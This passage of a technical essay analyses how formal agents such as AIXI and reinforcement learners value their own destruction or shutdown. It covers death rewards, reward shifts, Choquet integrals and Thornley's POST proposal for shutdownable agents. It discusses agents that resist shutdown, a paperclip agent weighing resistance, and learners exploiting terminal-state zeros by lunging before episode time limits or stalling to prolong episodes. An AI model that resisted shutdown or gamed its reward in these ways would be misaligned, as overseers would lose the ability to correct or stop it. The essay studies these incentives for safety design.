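An agent that satisfies the condition can't prefer destruction for its own sake, however bad the alternative. Suppose that world $S$ runs the agent's policy for three cycles and then stops, while world $T$ runs the same three cycles followed by seven more that the designers want the agent to avoid no matter what. They might want to set $U(S) = 0$ and $U(T) = -5$, but $T$ runs everything that $S$ runs, so the condition doesn't allow $U(T)$ to be below $U(S)$. Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't help, because it preserves their order. The designers can at most give the two worlds equal utility, which makes the agent indifferent between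 them.

The agent can still choose destruction for the sake of something else. Let world $W$ run the first three cycles and then a different program on hardware freed by the agent's destruction. $W$ lacks the seven later cycles and $T$ lacks the other program, so neither world runs everything the other does, and the condition allows the agent to rank either one higher. With $U(S) = 1$, $U(T) = 2$ and $U(W) = 3$, the agent would give up its machine only if doing so let the other program run.

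The same reasoning covers computations other than the agent's own. If additional suffering consists of additional computations, it can't make a world worse. Kosoy, in a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, calls this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework, and writes that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement. This version is the better choice for a modeller who wants an agent that can rank its own shutdown above some ways of continuing, since the original rules out such a ranking before the agent has any evidence.

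### An agent missing from its own hypothesis class

An embedded agent's world contains the agent, so a hypothesis that describes the world completely must also describe what the agent does. AIXI's hypothesis class contains no such hypothesis, because no algorithm can approximate AIXI from below. AIXI compares the values of different actions, and the action that seems best may change repeatedly as the approximations improve.

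One response is to let each hypothesis predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which applies the universal mixture to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. A hypothesis can then explain the agent's behaviour by the same rules as everything else. But joint AIXI is also too hard to approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the combined history may follow a distribution outside joint AIXI's own hypothesis class, even if the environment is computable.

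*Reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, offer a way around this. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. It avoids paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold in the question. For example, a program might ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, theorists can define a hypothesis class large enough to contain the agents that reason with it.

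*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds its agents on this idea. Their hypotheses are *universes*, which assign probabilities to the whole record of actions and percepts. The class of hypotheses must contain every computable universe, as well as the universe that results from pairing any policy with any environment the theory covers. Those policies must include the agent's own. The paper shows that reflective oracles meet these requirements, and that a related kind of oracle meets them for approximate agents, which can be made arbitrarily close to the exact one. It focuses mainly on agents that predict one another, such as two copies playing a prisoner's dilemma.

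When the class contains universes instead of environments, a single program can simulate the computer, produce the arm's movements from that simulation, and stop producing them once the simulated weight has landed, whereas under AIXI the next action always comes from outside the program. An agent that predicts its later actions, instead of assuming they will be the best available, could therefore predict that there will be none. However, the paper sets aside the possibility that the environment modifies an agent's policy. Its class may contain universes in which a weight destroys the agent's computer, but its list of requirements doesn't cover how the agent should handle them.

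Reflective oracles also solve only part of the problem. Many exist, and nobody has given a convincing reason to prefer one, so there are many reflective versions of AIXI. More importantly here, no physical computer contains such an oracle. The computer under the weight can run only an approximation, and the proof that an ideal agent belongs to its own class doesn't establish that the approximation has an accurate model of itself.

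*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the finite machine instead. Its agent is an automaton inside the state space of an environment that can simulate any algorithm. Parts of the state space serve as the automaton's inputs, outputs and internal memory, and the laws of the environment carry out its computations. Its memory size limits what it can compute. The machine has a physical location in this model, which it need not have in the universes of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. But the model defines the automaton by the computations the environment carries out for it, so the definition describes a working machine. To include the falling weight, a modeller would have to add states in which the same region no longer carries out those computations, and specify what inputs, if any, the agent then has.

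## Putting a value on a history that stops

An agent has no reason to avoid or seek the destruction of its machine until that outcome has a utility. The modeller has to choose this utility if the model represents destruction as a death-state or a crushed computer in a simulated room, but the usual formula for expected reward already gives a value to a history that stops.

### The hidden zero

In the recursive definition, the value of taking action $a_t$ after history $h$ is

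$$V(ha_t) \;=\; \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid ha_t)\,\bigl[\gamma_t r_t + V(ha_te_t)\bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in percept $e_t$, and the last term is the value of following the policy from then on. Leike and Hutter also divide by the sum of the remaining discounts. This rescales every action's value at a given history by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The sum has one term for each percept that could come next. Suppose that after "release" there is a 0.95 probability that the environment returns no percept. The probabilities in the sum then add up to only 0.05. An ordinary expected value would include one more term, 0.95 times the value of getting no percept. Leaving that term out has the same effect as setting that value to zero, so the formula treats a stopped history as if it earned zero reward in the cycle where it stopped and in every later one. This is why converting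 a semimeasure into an environment with a death-state preserves all values only if the death-percept's reward is zero.

Martin and colleagues show in Lemma 6 that an action certain to stop the percept stream has a value of zero whatever the rewards are, because every probability in the sum is zero. They then prove two theorems about an agent that knows its true environment.

- *Theorem 7.* If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. The proof assumes that some available action has a value other than zero. Since no reward is negative, that value must be positive, so the action beats the fatal one.
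- *Theorem 8.* If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available. Any other action leaves some chance of another percept, and every percept brings a negative reward, so its value is below zero.

Both theorems apply only when death is certain. An agent with positive rewards may still accept a high risk of dying if the possible reward is large enough. Theorem 8 also requires every reward to be strictly negative, because if the agent could receive 0 forever, surviving would be worth the same as dying.

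Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the agent's behaviour. When the reward equals the camera's bit, keeping the arm up from cycle 4 onwards is worth 0.1125, and releasing the weight is worth about 0.004. After the subtraction, the agent gets 0 when the weight is in view and −1 when it isn't. Keeping the arm up then loses 0.1 per cycle on average, for a total of −0.0125. Releasing the weight is worth about −0.002, because 95 times in 100 it ends the losses at once. The agent therefore drops the weight onto its own machine, although it still gets more for seeing the weight than for not seeing it.

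Theorists usually put AIXI's rewards between 0 and 1, which makes death the worst possible outcome, whereas rewards between −1 and 0 would make it the best. They use the usual range partly for convenience. Leike and Hutter, for example, require non-negative rewards for their results about values. A choice made to make a proof work can therefore determine whether the agent protects its computer.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself, and would do so once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They concede that such an agent would itself be a risk and that giving it a safe way to die is a hard design problem. Backups add another difficulty, because the value of zero applies only once the percept stream ends. If a backup would resume the agent,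 destroying one computer would not end the negative rewards, so the agent would have a reason to destroy the backup too, and perhaps to stop anyone from restarting it.

### Adding a constant to every reward

If the percepts never stop, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c\sum_t \gamma_t$ to the discounted total of every history. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) gives a short proof for the common case where each step's discount is $\gamma$ times the previous one. In that case, adding $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward raises the value of every state by $c$, and the differences in value between actions stay the same. Leike and Hutter likewise say that rescaling rewards is harmless if the environment is a proper measure.

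If the percepts can stop, the agent collects the constant only while they continue. The constant adds $c\,T$ to a policy's value, where $T$ is the policy's expected discounted lifetime, the sum over all cycles of the cycle's discount times the probability of receiving a percept in it. $T is larger for policies that keep the agent alive longer, so adding a positive constant rewards survival and adding a negative one penalises it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is still harmless, because the hidden zero stays zero.

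The remedy is to use an environment with a death-state, where death has an explicit reward, and add $c$ to the reward in the death-percept as well. Every cycle's reward then includes the constant, whether the agent is alive or dead, so all policies again gain the same amount.

Work on *reward shaping*, which adds rewards to speed up learning without changing the task, led to an equivalent rule. The standard method gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for the terms from the first and last states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the last state's term must not depend on the learner's actions, and that the standard way to ensure this is to set the potential to zero in every terminal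 state.

A constant shift is the special case in which every state has the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a shift can change the best policy in tasks with terminal states, because the potential of a terminal state should be zero. If we set it to zero, the extra reward for the last move becomes $c/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving $c$ at that step and every later one. This has the same effect as shifting the death reward by $c$.

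### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter give a small example in which all of this can be calculated exactly. In their "perilous" environment, the agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe. Each time the agent takes action 2, with probability 1/2 no percept comes and the agent doesn't receive that step's reward. The discount at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$.

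The policy that always takes action 1 receives 1 at every step, so its value is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$. The policy that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step $t$ only if the stream has survived $t$ risks, and the probability of that is $2^{-t}$.

| Step | Discount | Probability that the reward arrives | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
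| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/32 |
| $t$ | $2^{-t}$ | $2^{-t}$ | 2 | $2\cdot 4^{-t}$ |

The contributions add up to 2/3, so the safe policy is better. Since the agent faces the same choice at every step it reaches, no mixture of the two actions can beat the safe policy.

The values 1 and 2/3 are Wyeth and Hutter's. The variations below are arithmetic on their example.

*An explicit death reward.* Suppose the agent receives $d$ at every step after the stream would have stopped, starting with the fatal step itself. Under the risky policy, it is dead at step $t$ with probability $1-2^{-t}$, which adds

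$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\,(1-2^{-t})\,d \;=\; \bigl(1-\tfrac13\bigr)\,d \;=\; \tfrac23\,d.$$

The risky policy is now worth $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 d$. This equals 1 when $d = \tfrac12$, and the agent takes the risk for any larger $d$. At $d = 0.6$, being dead is still worth less than the safe action, but the agent chooses the risky one because it may receive a reward of 2 first.

If we subtract 1 from both rewards and leave the death reward at zero, the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky policy is worth 1/3, so the risky policy is now better. This happens because the safe policy has a discounted lifetime of 1 and loses 1, while the risky policy has an expected discounted lifetime of only 1/3 and loses 1/3. If we subtract 1 from the death reward too, the risky policy is worth $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac13$, and the safe policy is again ahead by 1/3.

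Subtracting 3 instead makes both rewards negative, −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3. An action certain to stop the stream would be worth 0, more than either policy, as Theorem 8 requires.

If action 2 gave a reward of $r$ instead of 2, always taking it would be worth $r/3$. With $r$ above 3, the agent would choose a 50% chance of death at every step. Theorem 7 allows this because it rules out only choosing certain death.

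Normalisation rescales the probabilities so that some percept always comes, which removes the danger. The only percept that can follow action 2 now has probability 1, so the risky policy receives a reward of 2 at every step and is worth 2.

### The worst continuation

These calculations treat the missing probability as the chance that the history stops, except for normalisation, which removes it. If the missing probability instead represents ignorance, the agent's beliefs form a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter then evaluate a policy by its *Choquet integral*, which here is the policy's lowest expected utility across the measures in the set.

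To apply this to the policy that always takes action 2, suppose that 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. The model predicts nothing at all with probability 1/2, one cycle and then nothing more with probability 1/4, and so on. Once the predictions stop, the worst possible continuation is a reward of 1 at every later step.

| Cycles predicted | Probability | Reward so far | Worst continuation | Lowest possible total |
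|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| $n$ | $2^{-(n+1)}$ | $2-2^{1-n}$ | $2^{-n}$ | $2-2^{-n}$ |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 4/3. The formal definition reaches the same number by a different route. For a utility function $f$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu \;=\; \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db,$$

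where $\nu(f \ge b)$ is the probability that the agent is guaranteed a total of at least $b$, however its ignorance is resolved. In the example, a total of up to 1 has a guaranteed probability of 1. Totals between 1 and 1.5 have a guaranteed probability of 1/2, and totals between 1.5 and 1.75 have one of 1/4. The integral is therefore $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$.

Since the safe policy is still worth 1, an agent that uses this rule chooses the risky policy. Although it assumes the worst, it takes more risk than an agent that treats the missing probability as death, because the lowest reward it considers possible is 1, while death gives 0. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards reverses its choice, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros and the risky policy is worth 2/3 again. Wyeth and Hutter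 prove more generally (Theorem 11) that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value if the set of possible rewards is finite, contains 0 and has no negative members.

Adding a constant to every possible reward doesn't affect the worst-continuation rule, because the lowest reward moves with the others. With rewards 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 2, the risky policy is worth 1/3 and the safe one 0, so the gap is still 1/3. The reversal in Theorem 8 doesn't occur either. If all rewards are negative, the worst continuation after the predictions end is the lowest reward forever, so the agent gains nothing by ending them.

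Wyeth and Hutter admit that treating the loss as ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. They do find that the Choquet value can be approximated from below if the environment and the utility function can, whereas the value under the death interpretation with negative rewards generally cannot. This matters to someone who wants to approximate the agent, but it does not establish how bad the loss of a computer is.

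### Counting only endless histories

The older, iterative definition of AIXI's value, which counts only the rewards in endless histories, treats stopping more harshly. Written without the rescaling factor, the two definitions are

$$\text{iterative:}\quad \lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}} \nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k r_k, \qquad \text{recursive:}\quad \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}} \nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\,\gamma_m r_m.$$

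The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability of surviving long enough to receive it. The iterative definition multiplies the total reward by the probability of surviving to cycle $m$, then takes the limit as $m$ goes to infinity.

For the risky policy, the total after $m$ steps is $2-2^{1-m}$ and the probability of surviving that long is $2^{-m}$. Their product tends to 0, so the iterative value is 0, and it would still be 0 if action 2 gave a reward of a million. Any policy with a fixed risk of stopping at each step, however small, also has value 0. An agent with non-negative rewards would therefore prefer even the smallest positive safe reward to a huge one with a one-in-a-billion risk of stopping at every step. With negative rewards, the distortion favors risk, because eventual death cancels all earlier losses.

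Leike and Hutter describe this value as one that "conditions on surviving forever", but it doesn't divide by the probability of survival, as conditioning in probability theory would. Dividing by that probability, $2^{-m}$, would give the risky policy a value of 2, the same as normalisation does.

The 2015 paper takes no position on whether it is reasonable to assume that an environment can end. It favors the recursive definition because an algorithm can then approach a nearly optimal policy through successive approximations. Under the iterative definition with an infinite horizon, this is impossible for at least some versions of AIXI. The paper writes $V$ for the iterative value and $W$ for the recursive one, but Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), swaps the letters.

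The perilous environment now has these values.

| Convention | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping earns 0 (recursive) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Stopping earns 1/2 per step | 1 | 1 | either |
| Both rewards lowered by 1, stopping earns 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Both rewards lowered by 1, stopping earns −1 per step | 0 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
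| Normalised | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only endless histories count (iterative) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the original rewards, every convention in the table matches some value of the death reward $d$ in the formula $\tfrac23+\tfrac23d$. The iterative value corresponds to $d=-1$, the worst continuation to $d=1$ and normalisation to $d=2$. Choosing a convention therefore amounts to choosing a death reward, even if the modeller never specifies one.

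### Utilities that leave the agent without a best policy

Once the outcome space includes stopped histories, a modeller can assign them utilities without using rewards. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition still requires that stopping very late be worth almost the same as not stopping. Discounted rewards, including a discounted death reward, satisfy this condition. After $n$ cycles of the perilous environment, the remaining discounts add up to $2^{-n}$, so a death reward of $d$ per step can contribute at most $2^{-n}d$.

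A flat bonus for stopping violates the condition. Suppose the designers want an agent that accepts its destruction, so they add 1 to the utility of every history that stops, whenever it stops. The agent earns a reward of 1 in each cycle $t$, discounted by $2^{-t}$, and has an action that is certain to stop the stream. Stopping after $n$ cycles gives a utility of $(1-2^{-n})+1 = 2-2^{-n}$. No policy is best, because stopping one cycle later always gives more, but never stopping gives only 1.

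The designers can avoid this by assigning death a reward of 2 per cycle, discounted like other rewards. Stopping after $n$ cycles is then worth $(1-2^{-n}) + 2\cdot 2^{-n} = 1+2^{-n}$, so the best policy is to stop at once.

To see why continuity guarantees a best policy, take an infinite list of policies whose values approach the supremum. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to behave in the first cycle, so infinitely many policies on the list behave the same way there. Infinitely many of those also agree in the second cycle, and so on. Combining these shared choices gives a single policy that, for any number of cycles, agrees with some policies on the list for that long. If the utility function is continuous, what happens after enough cycles makes almost no difference to utility, so the combined policy's value equals the supremum. This last step fails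 with the flat bonus, because the policies that stop after $n$ cycles agree for longer and longer with the policy that never stops, but their values approach 2 while its value is 1.

### Terminal states in working learners

The hidden zero also appears in reinforcement-learning software. Many programs keep an estimate $v(s)$ of the future reward from each state. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, the program adjusts $v(s)$ towards a target:

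$$\text{target} \;=\; \begin{cases} r & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal},\\ r + \gamma\,v(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Using one estimate to update another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. Dropping the second term at a terminal state is the same as setting that state's value to zero.

Translating a model into code can change the agent's choice, because software still rewards the last move before a terminal state, while the perilous environment gives no reward for the fatal step. If action 2 gave its reward of 2 before the stream stopped, always taking it would have a value of 4/3, and the agent would take the risk.

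*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when programs apply the zero to the wrong kind of ending. Training usually proceeds in *episodes*, and a time limit ends each one after a fixed number of steps so that the learner can start again elsewhere. Many programs treated these cut-offs as terminal states. If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues give the learner the remaining time as an input. If it is only a training convenience, they keep the future term in the target.

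One of their examples shows how a learner can exploit the zero. The learner starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, where every step gives a reward of -1. A learner that knows the remaining time can learn to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before it receives any negative reward.

The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, a learner that received the remaining time as an input threw itself forward just before the end, because the fall that followed didn't reduce its reward. Restoring the future term at the time limit let a learner trained on 200-step episodes hop for at least a million steps. In one configuration, a learner without the time input stood still to collect the bonus for staying alive, so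 a positive constant acted as a reward for survival. Pardo and colleagues used ten random seeds for each task with a neural-network learner.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found effects like those of Theorems 7 and 8 in *adversarial imitation learning*, where a learner copies an expert's demonstrations. A second program, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert, and the learner's reward for that step increases with $D$. Two common reward formulas are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. Because terminal states earn zero, the first formula encourages the learner to prolong the episode and the second encourages it to end the episode, whatever the expert did.

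They illustrate this with a task in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. With their discriminator values, moving from 1 to 2 gives a reward of about 0.3, moving from 2 to the goal gives about 0.477, and stepping back gives almost nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the detour is worth about 1.06, more than the roughly 0.77 for copying the expert's route.

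In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward regardless of the demonstrations. On Hopper, the learner still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because staying upright keeps the episode going. The same reward formula failed completely on tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block, even with 600 human demonstrations, because those tasks involved finishing quickly and finishing ended the rewards.

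They solved this by learning a reward for the terminal state as well. They added a marker to the data that shows when an episode has ended, so that the discriminator could classify whether the expert would have ended it there. The return from the final move then includes a discounted sum of the learned terminal reward $r_a$, equal to $\gamma r_a/(1-\gamma)$. With this change, the learner quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations on the arm tasks. Adding the closed-form sum directly was much less stable than letting the learner estimate it step by step. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a practical drawback, which is that someone has to modify each environment to include the extra states.

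Current libraries distinguish the two kinds of ending. Since version 0.26, Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, has reported *termination*, such as success or a robot falling over, separately from *truncation*, such as an external time limit. Earlier versions signalled both with a single flag, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many programs had treated them as identical. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of Gymnasium's documentation, gives the rule for programmers to follow: multiply the future term by one minus the termination signal, so that the term disappears only at a true terminal state. A page called *time limits* in another library's documentation gives the same rule. This corrects where the zero applies, but a terminal state is still worth zero by default, so a developer who wants another value has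 to build it into the rewards.

In all these experiments, the terminal state concerns a simulated body. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) lists Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid as environments with a "natural" terminal condition besides the time limit. In the version of Hopper that Pardo and colleagues used, an episode ends when the simulated robot drops below a height of 0.7 metres. The training program then records the fall, resets the simulation and starts another episode on the same computer. The states don't describe that computer. A learner that avoids termination has learned to keep a simulated robot upright, and its behaviour is no evidence of how it would treat the machine that runs it.

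## When destruction lies outside the utility function's domain

The formula for expected reward gives a stopped history a value of zero, even if nobody chose that number. Other utility functions have no such default. Suppose a modeller writes a utility function for two states, "weight in view" and "weight out of view", and the agent later learns that releasing the weight can crush its computer. The function has no entry for a crushed computer, so the utility of that outcome is undefined.

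### No utility, zero utility and indifference

An outcome has *no utility* if it lies outside the utility function's domain, the set of outcomes to which the function assigns numbers. The expected utility of any action that might lead to such an outcome is undefined, because one term of the sum is missing.

An outcome with *utility zero* is inside the utility function's domain, so the agent can compare it with the other outcomes there. Whether zero is good or bad depends on the other utilities, as with a death reward of zero.

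An agent is *indifferent* between two outcomes when it assigns them the same utility. If carrying on as usual is worth 1 and the agent is indifferent between that and destruction, then destruction is also worth 1.

The classic theorems about expected utility don't determine a utility for destruction when it is outside the function's domain. The theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s starts from a fixed set of outcomes and an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over those outcomes. If the preferences meet four conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One condition, *completeness*, requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries over outcomes in the set. If destruction isn't in the set, the agent can satisfy completeness without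 comparing destruction with anything. The theorem also leaves the zero point of the utility scale arbitrary, so zero isn't a natural default for a missing outcome.

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If the weight lands on the computer in one of those states, the act "release" must have a consequence there. The modeller can add "destroyed" to the list of consequences or reuse one that describes something else. The theorem takes the list as given, so it can't be used to check whether the list is right.

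### A one per cent chance of ten

Suppose a safe action is worth 1. A risky action leads to an outcome worth 10 with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise it destroys the machine. The expected utility of the risky action is

$$0.01 \times 10 \;+\; 0.99 \times u(\text{destroyed}),$$

and $u(\text{destroyed})$ doesn't exist. The theory therefore doesn't determine what the agent does. A working program will do something, but what it does depends on how the programmers handled the missing term.

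They might drop the missing outcome and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The risky action is then worth $(0.01 \times 10)/0.01 = 10$, and the agent takes it. This is the action's expected utility *given that the machine survives*. The probability of survival cancels out, so the agent would take the same gamble even if that probability were one in a billion.

Alternatively, the agent might mistake destruction for an outcome that its model does contain. If it expects to carry on as usual after the accident, and carrying on is worth 1, the risky action is worth $0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09$. The agent still takes the risk, though the margin is small. If it instead mistakes destruction for an outcome worth 0.5, the risky action is worth 0.595, and the agent declines.

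Finally, the modeller can add destruction to the domain with a utility of zero, which makes the risky action worth 0.1. Deleting the missing term without rescaling, as in the formula for expected reward, gives the same number.

| Treatment of destruction | Value of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left undefined | none | undetermined |
| Dropped, the rest rescaled | 10 | risky |
| Mistaken for carrying on, worth 1 | 1.09 | risky |
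| Added with utility 0 | 0.1 | safe |

If destruction has utility $d$, the risky action has expected utility $0.1 + 0.99d$, which exceeds 1 only when $d$ is above about 0.91. The modeller can therefore settle this choice without an exact figure for $d$, by deciding whether destruction is nearly as good as the safe outcome.

Dropping the outcome, however, isn't equivalent to giving destruction any fixed value $d$. An agent that conditions on survival is indifferent between a 1 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10, with destruction otherwise. A fixed value would produce that indifference only if $d = 10$. But the agent is also indifferent if the outcome is worth 5, which would require $d = 5$. Normalisation did match a single death reward in the perilous environment, but only because that environment had one dangerous action.

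### Enlarging the domain

The obvious repair is to add destruction to the outcomes and give it a probability and a utility. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had overlooked. The probabilities of the old possibilities shrink to make room for the new one, but the ratios between them stay the same.

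For example, an agent that has never considered destruction might expect the weight to be in view after "release" with probability 0.4 and out of view with probability 0.6. It then realises that "release" has a 0.95 probability of crushing its computer. The agent reverses normalisation by scaling the old probabilities down to 0.02 and 0.03, which keeps their ratio at 2 to 3.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get. Keeping the old ratios is also questionable when the discovery is evidence about the old outcomes. If the agent discovers that the weight can crush a computer by learning how heavy the weight is, it should also expect the grip to stick less often. The agent's preferences among the old outcomes stay the same, but it has to form new preferences about the new one.

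Wyeth and Hutter give one automatic way to assign utilities to stopped histories. It extends any non-negative utility function on endless histories by giving each stopped history the lowest utility of any endless history that begins the same way. Their Lemma 12 states that the ordinary expected utility of this extended function equals the Choquet integral of the original. An agent that treats missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst therefore acts exactly like one that treats it as death and gives death the utility of the worst continuation.

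In the one per cent example, the agent refuses the gamble if the worst possible continuation is worth 0. If every continuation is worth at least 0.95, the method assigns destruction 0.95, the risky action is worth about 1.04, and the agent accepts. The method always gives destruction the same value as the worst continuation, so a designer who wants that value to be higher or lower has to assign the utilities by hand.

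Sometimes the agent replaces its whole model instead of adding one outcome. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

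De Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into the old model and apply the old utility function there. The translation $\phi$ can be uncertain, in which case the new state gets an average:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) \;=\; \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

To find $\phi$, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, the answer should be close to the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar percepts. He measures the mismatches with a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, adds them up, and has a program search for the translations with the smallest total.

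He tested this on an agent that has utility 1 at the right-hand end of a corridor and 0 elsewhere. The agent can observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its old model of the corridor has four locations, and its new model has five. In the best of ten searches, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old inner ones. The new right-hand end therefore has utility 1 and every other location has utility 0, as one would hope.

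The method is less promising for destruction. Suppose the old model contains only "weight in view" and "weight out of view", and the new one adds "computer crushed". De Blanc's models produce a percept in every state, and he doesn't consider changes to the set of percepts, so the modeller must pretend that the crushed computer still receives something, say endless 0s. The only old state that produces 0s is "weight out of view", so the search would probably match the crushed computer with that state and give it the same utility. If the agent's goal is to keep the weight out of view, destruction would then get the highest utility.

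De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. He also describes a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has a single model with utilities for only some of its states and must extend them to the rest. An agent whose utility function leaves out destruction faces this harder version, and de Blanc doesn't offer a method for it.

### Declining to compare

A designer may want to leave some gaps in an agent's preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), so that they let people shut them down. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of equal length, but none between trajectories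 of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that lacks a preference is indifferent if any improvement to X would make it prefer X, and has a *preferential gap* if some improvement to X would leave it still choosing at random. An agent that was indifferent about shutdown would start to resist it as soon as a longer life offered slightly more. A POST agent instead has a preferential gap between shorter and longer lives, and it would still choose at random however much either was improved.

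No single utility function can represent such an agent. Suppose it lacks a preference between a short trajectory X and a long trajectory Y, and also between X and an improved version of Y. A single function would have to assign all three the same utility, but the agent prefers the improved version of Y to the original. Thornley therefore gives the agent a separate utility function for each trajectory length.

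The agent also has to choose between lotteries. Thornley argues that a competent agent will never rule out any length, so each of its options will give every length some probability. His choice rule has three parts.

- *Neutrality.* If X is at least as good as Y given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X over Y.
- *Neutrality+.* If neither option wins in this way, the agent adds up each option's expected utilities given each length, without weighting them by how probable the lengths are, and chooses the option with the higher sum.
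- *Maximality.* With more than two options, the agent never chooses one that it disprefers to another, and chooses at random among those that remain.

To illustrate the first part, Thornley imagines a badly trained agent that wants only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip immediately and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but raises that chance to 90 per cent. Resisting gives more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. But allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2), so the agent allows it. Thornley expects the same result in almost all situations, because resisting nearly always uses up resources.

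Neutrality+ lets the agent invest. Suppose one option earns $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The first option yields 1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a sum of 2. The second yields 0 given early shutdown and 3 given late shutdown, for a sum of 3, so the agent invests. Adding these payoffs requires a common scale for outcomes in which the agent runs for different lengths of time. Designers can set that scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular lotteries.

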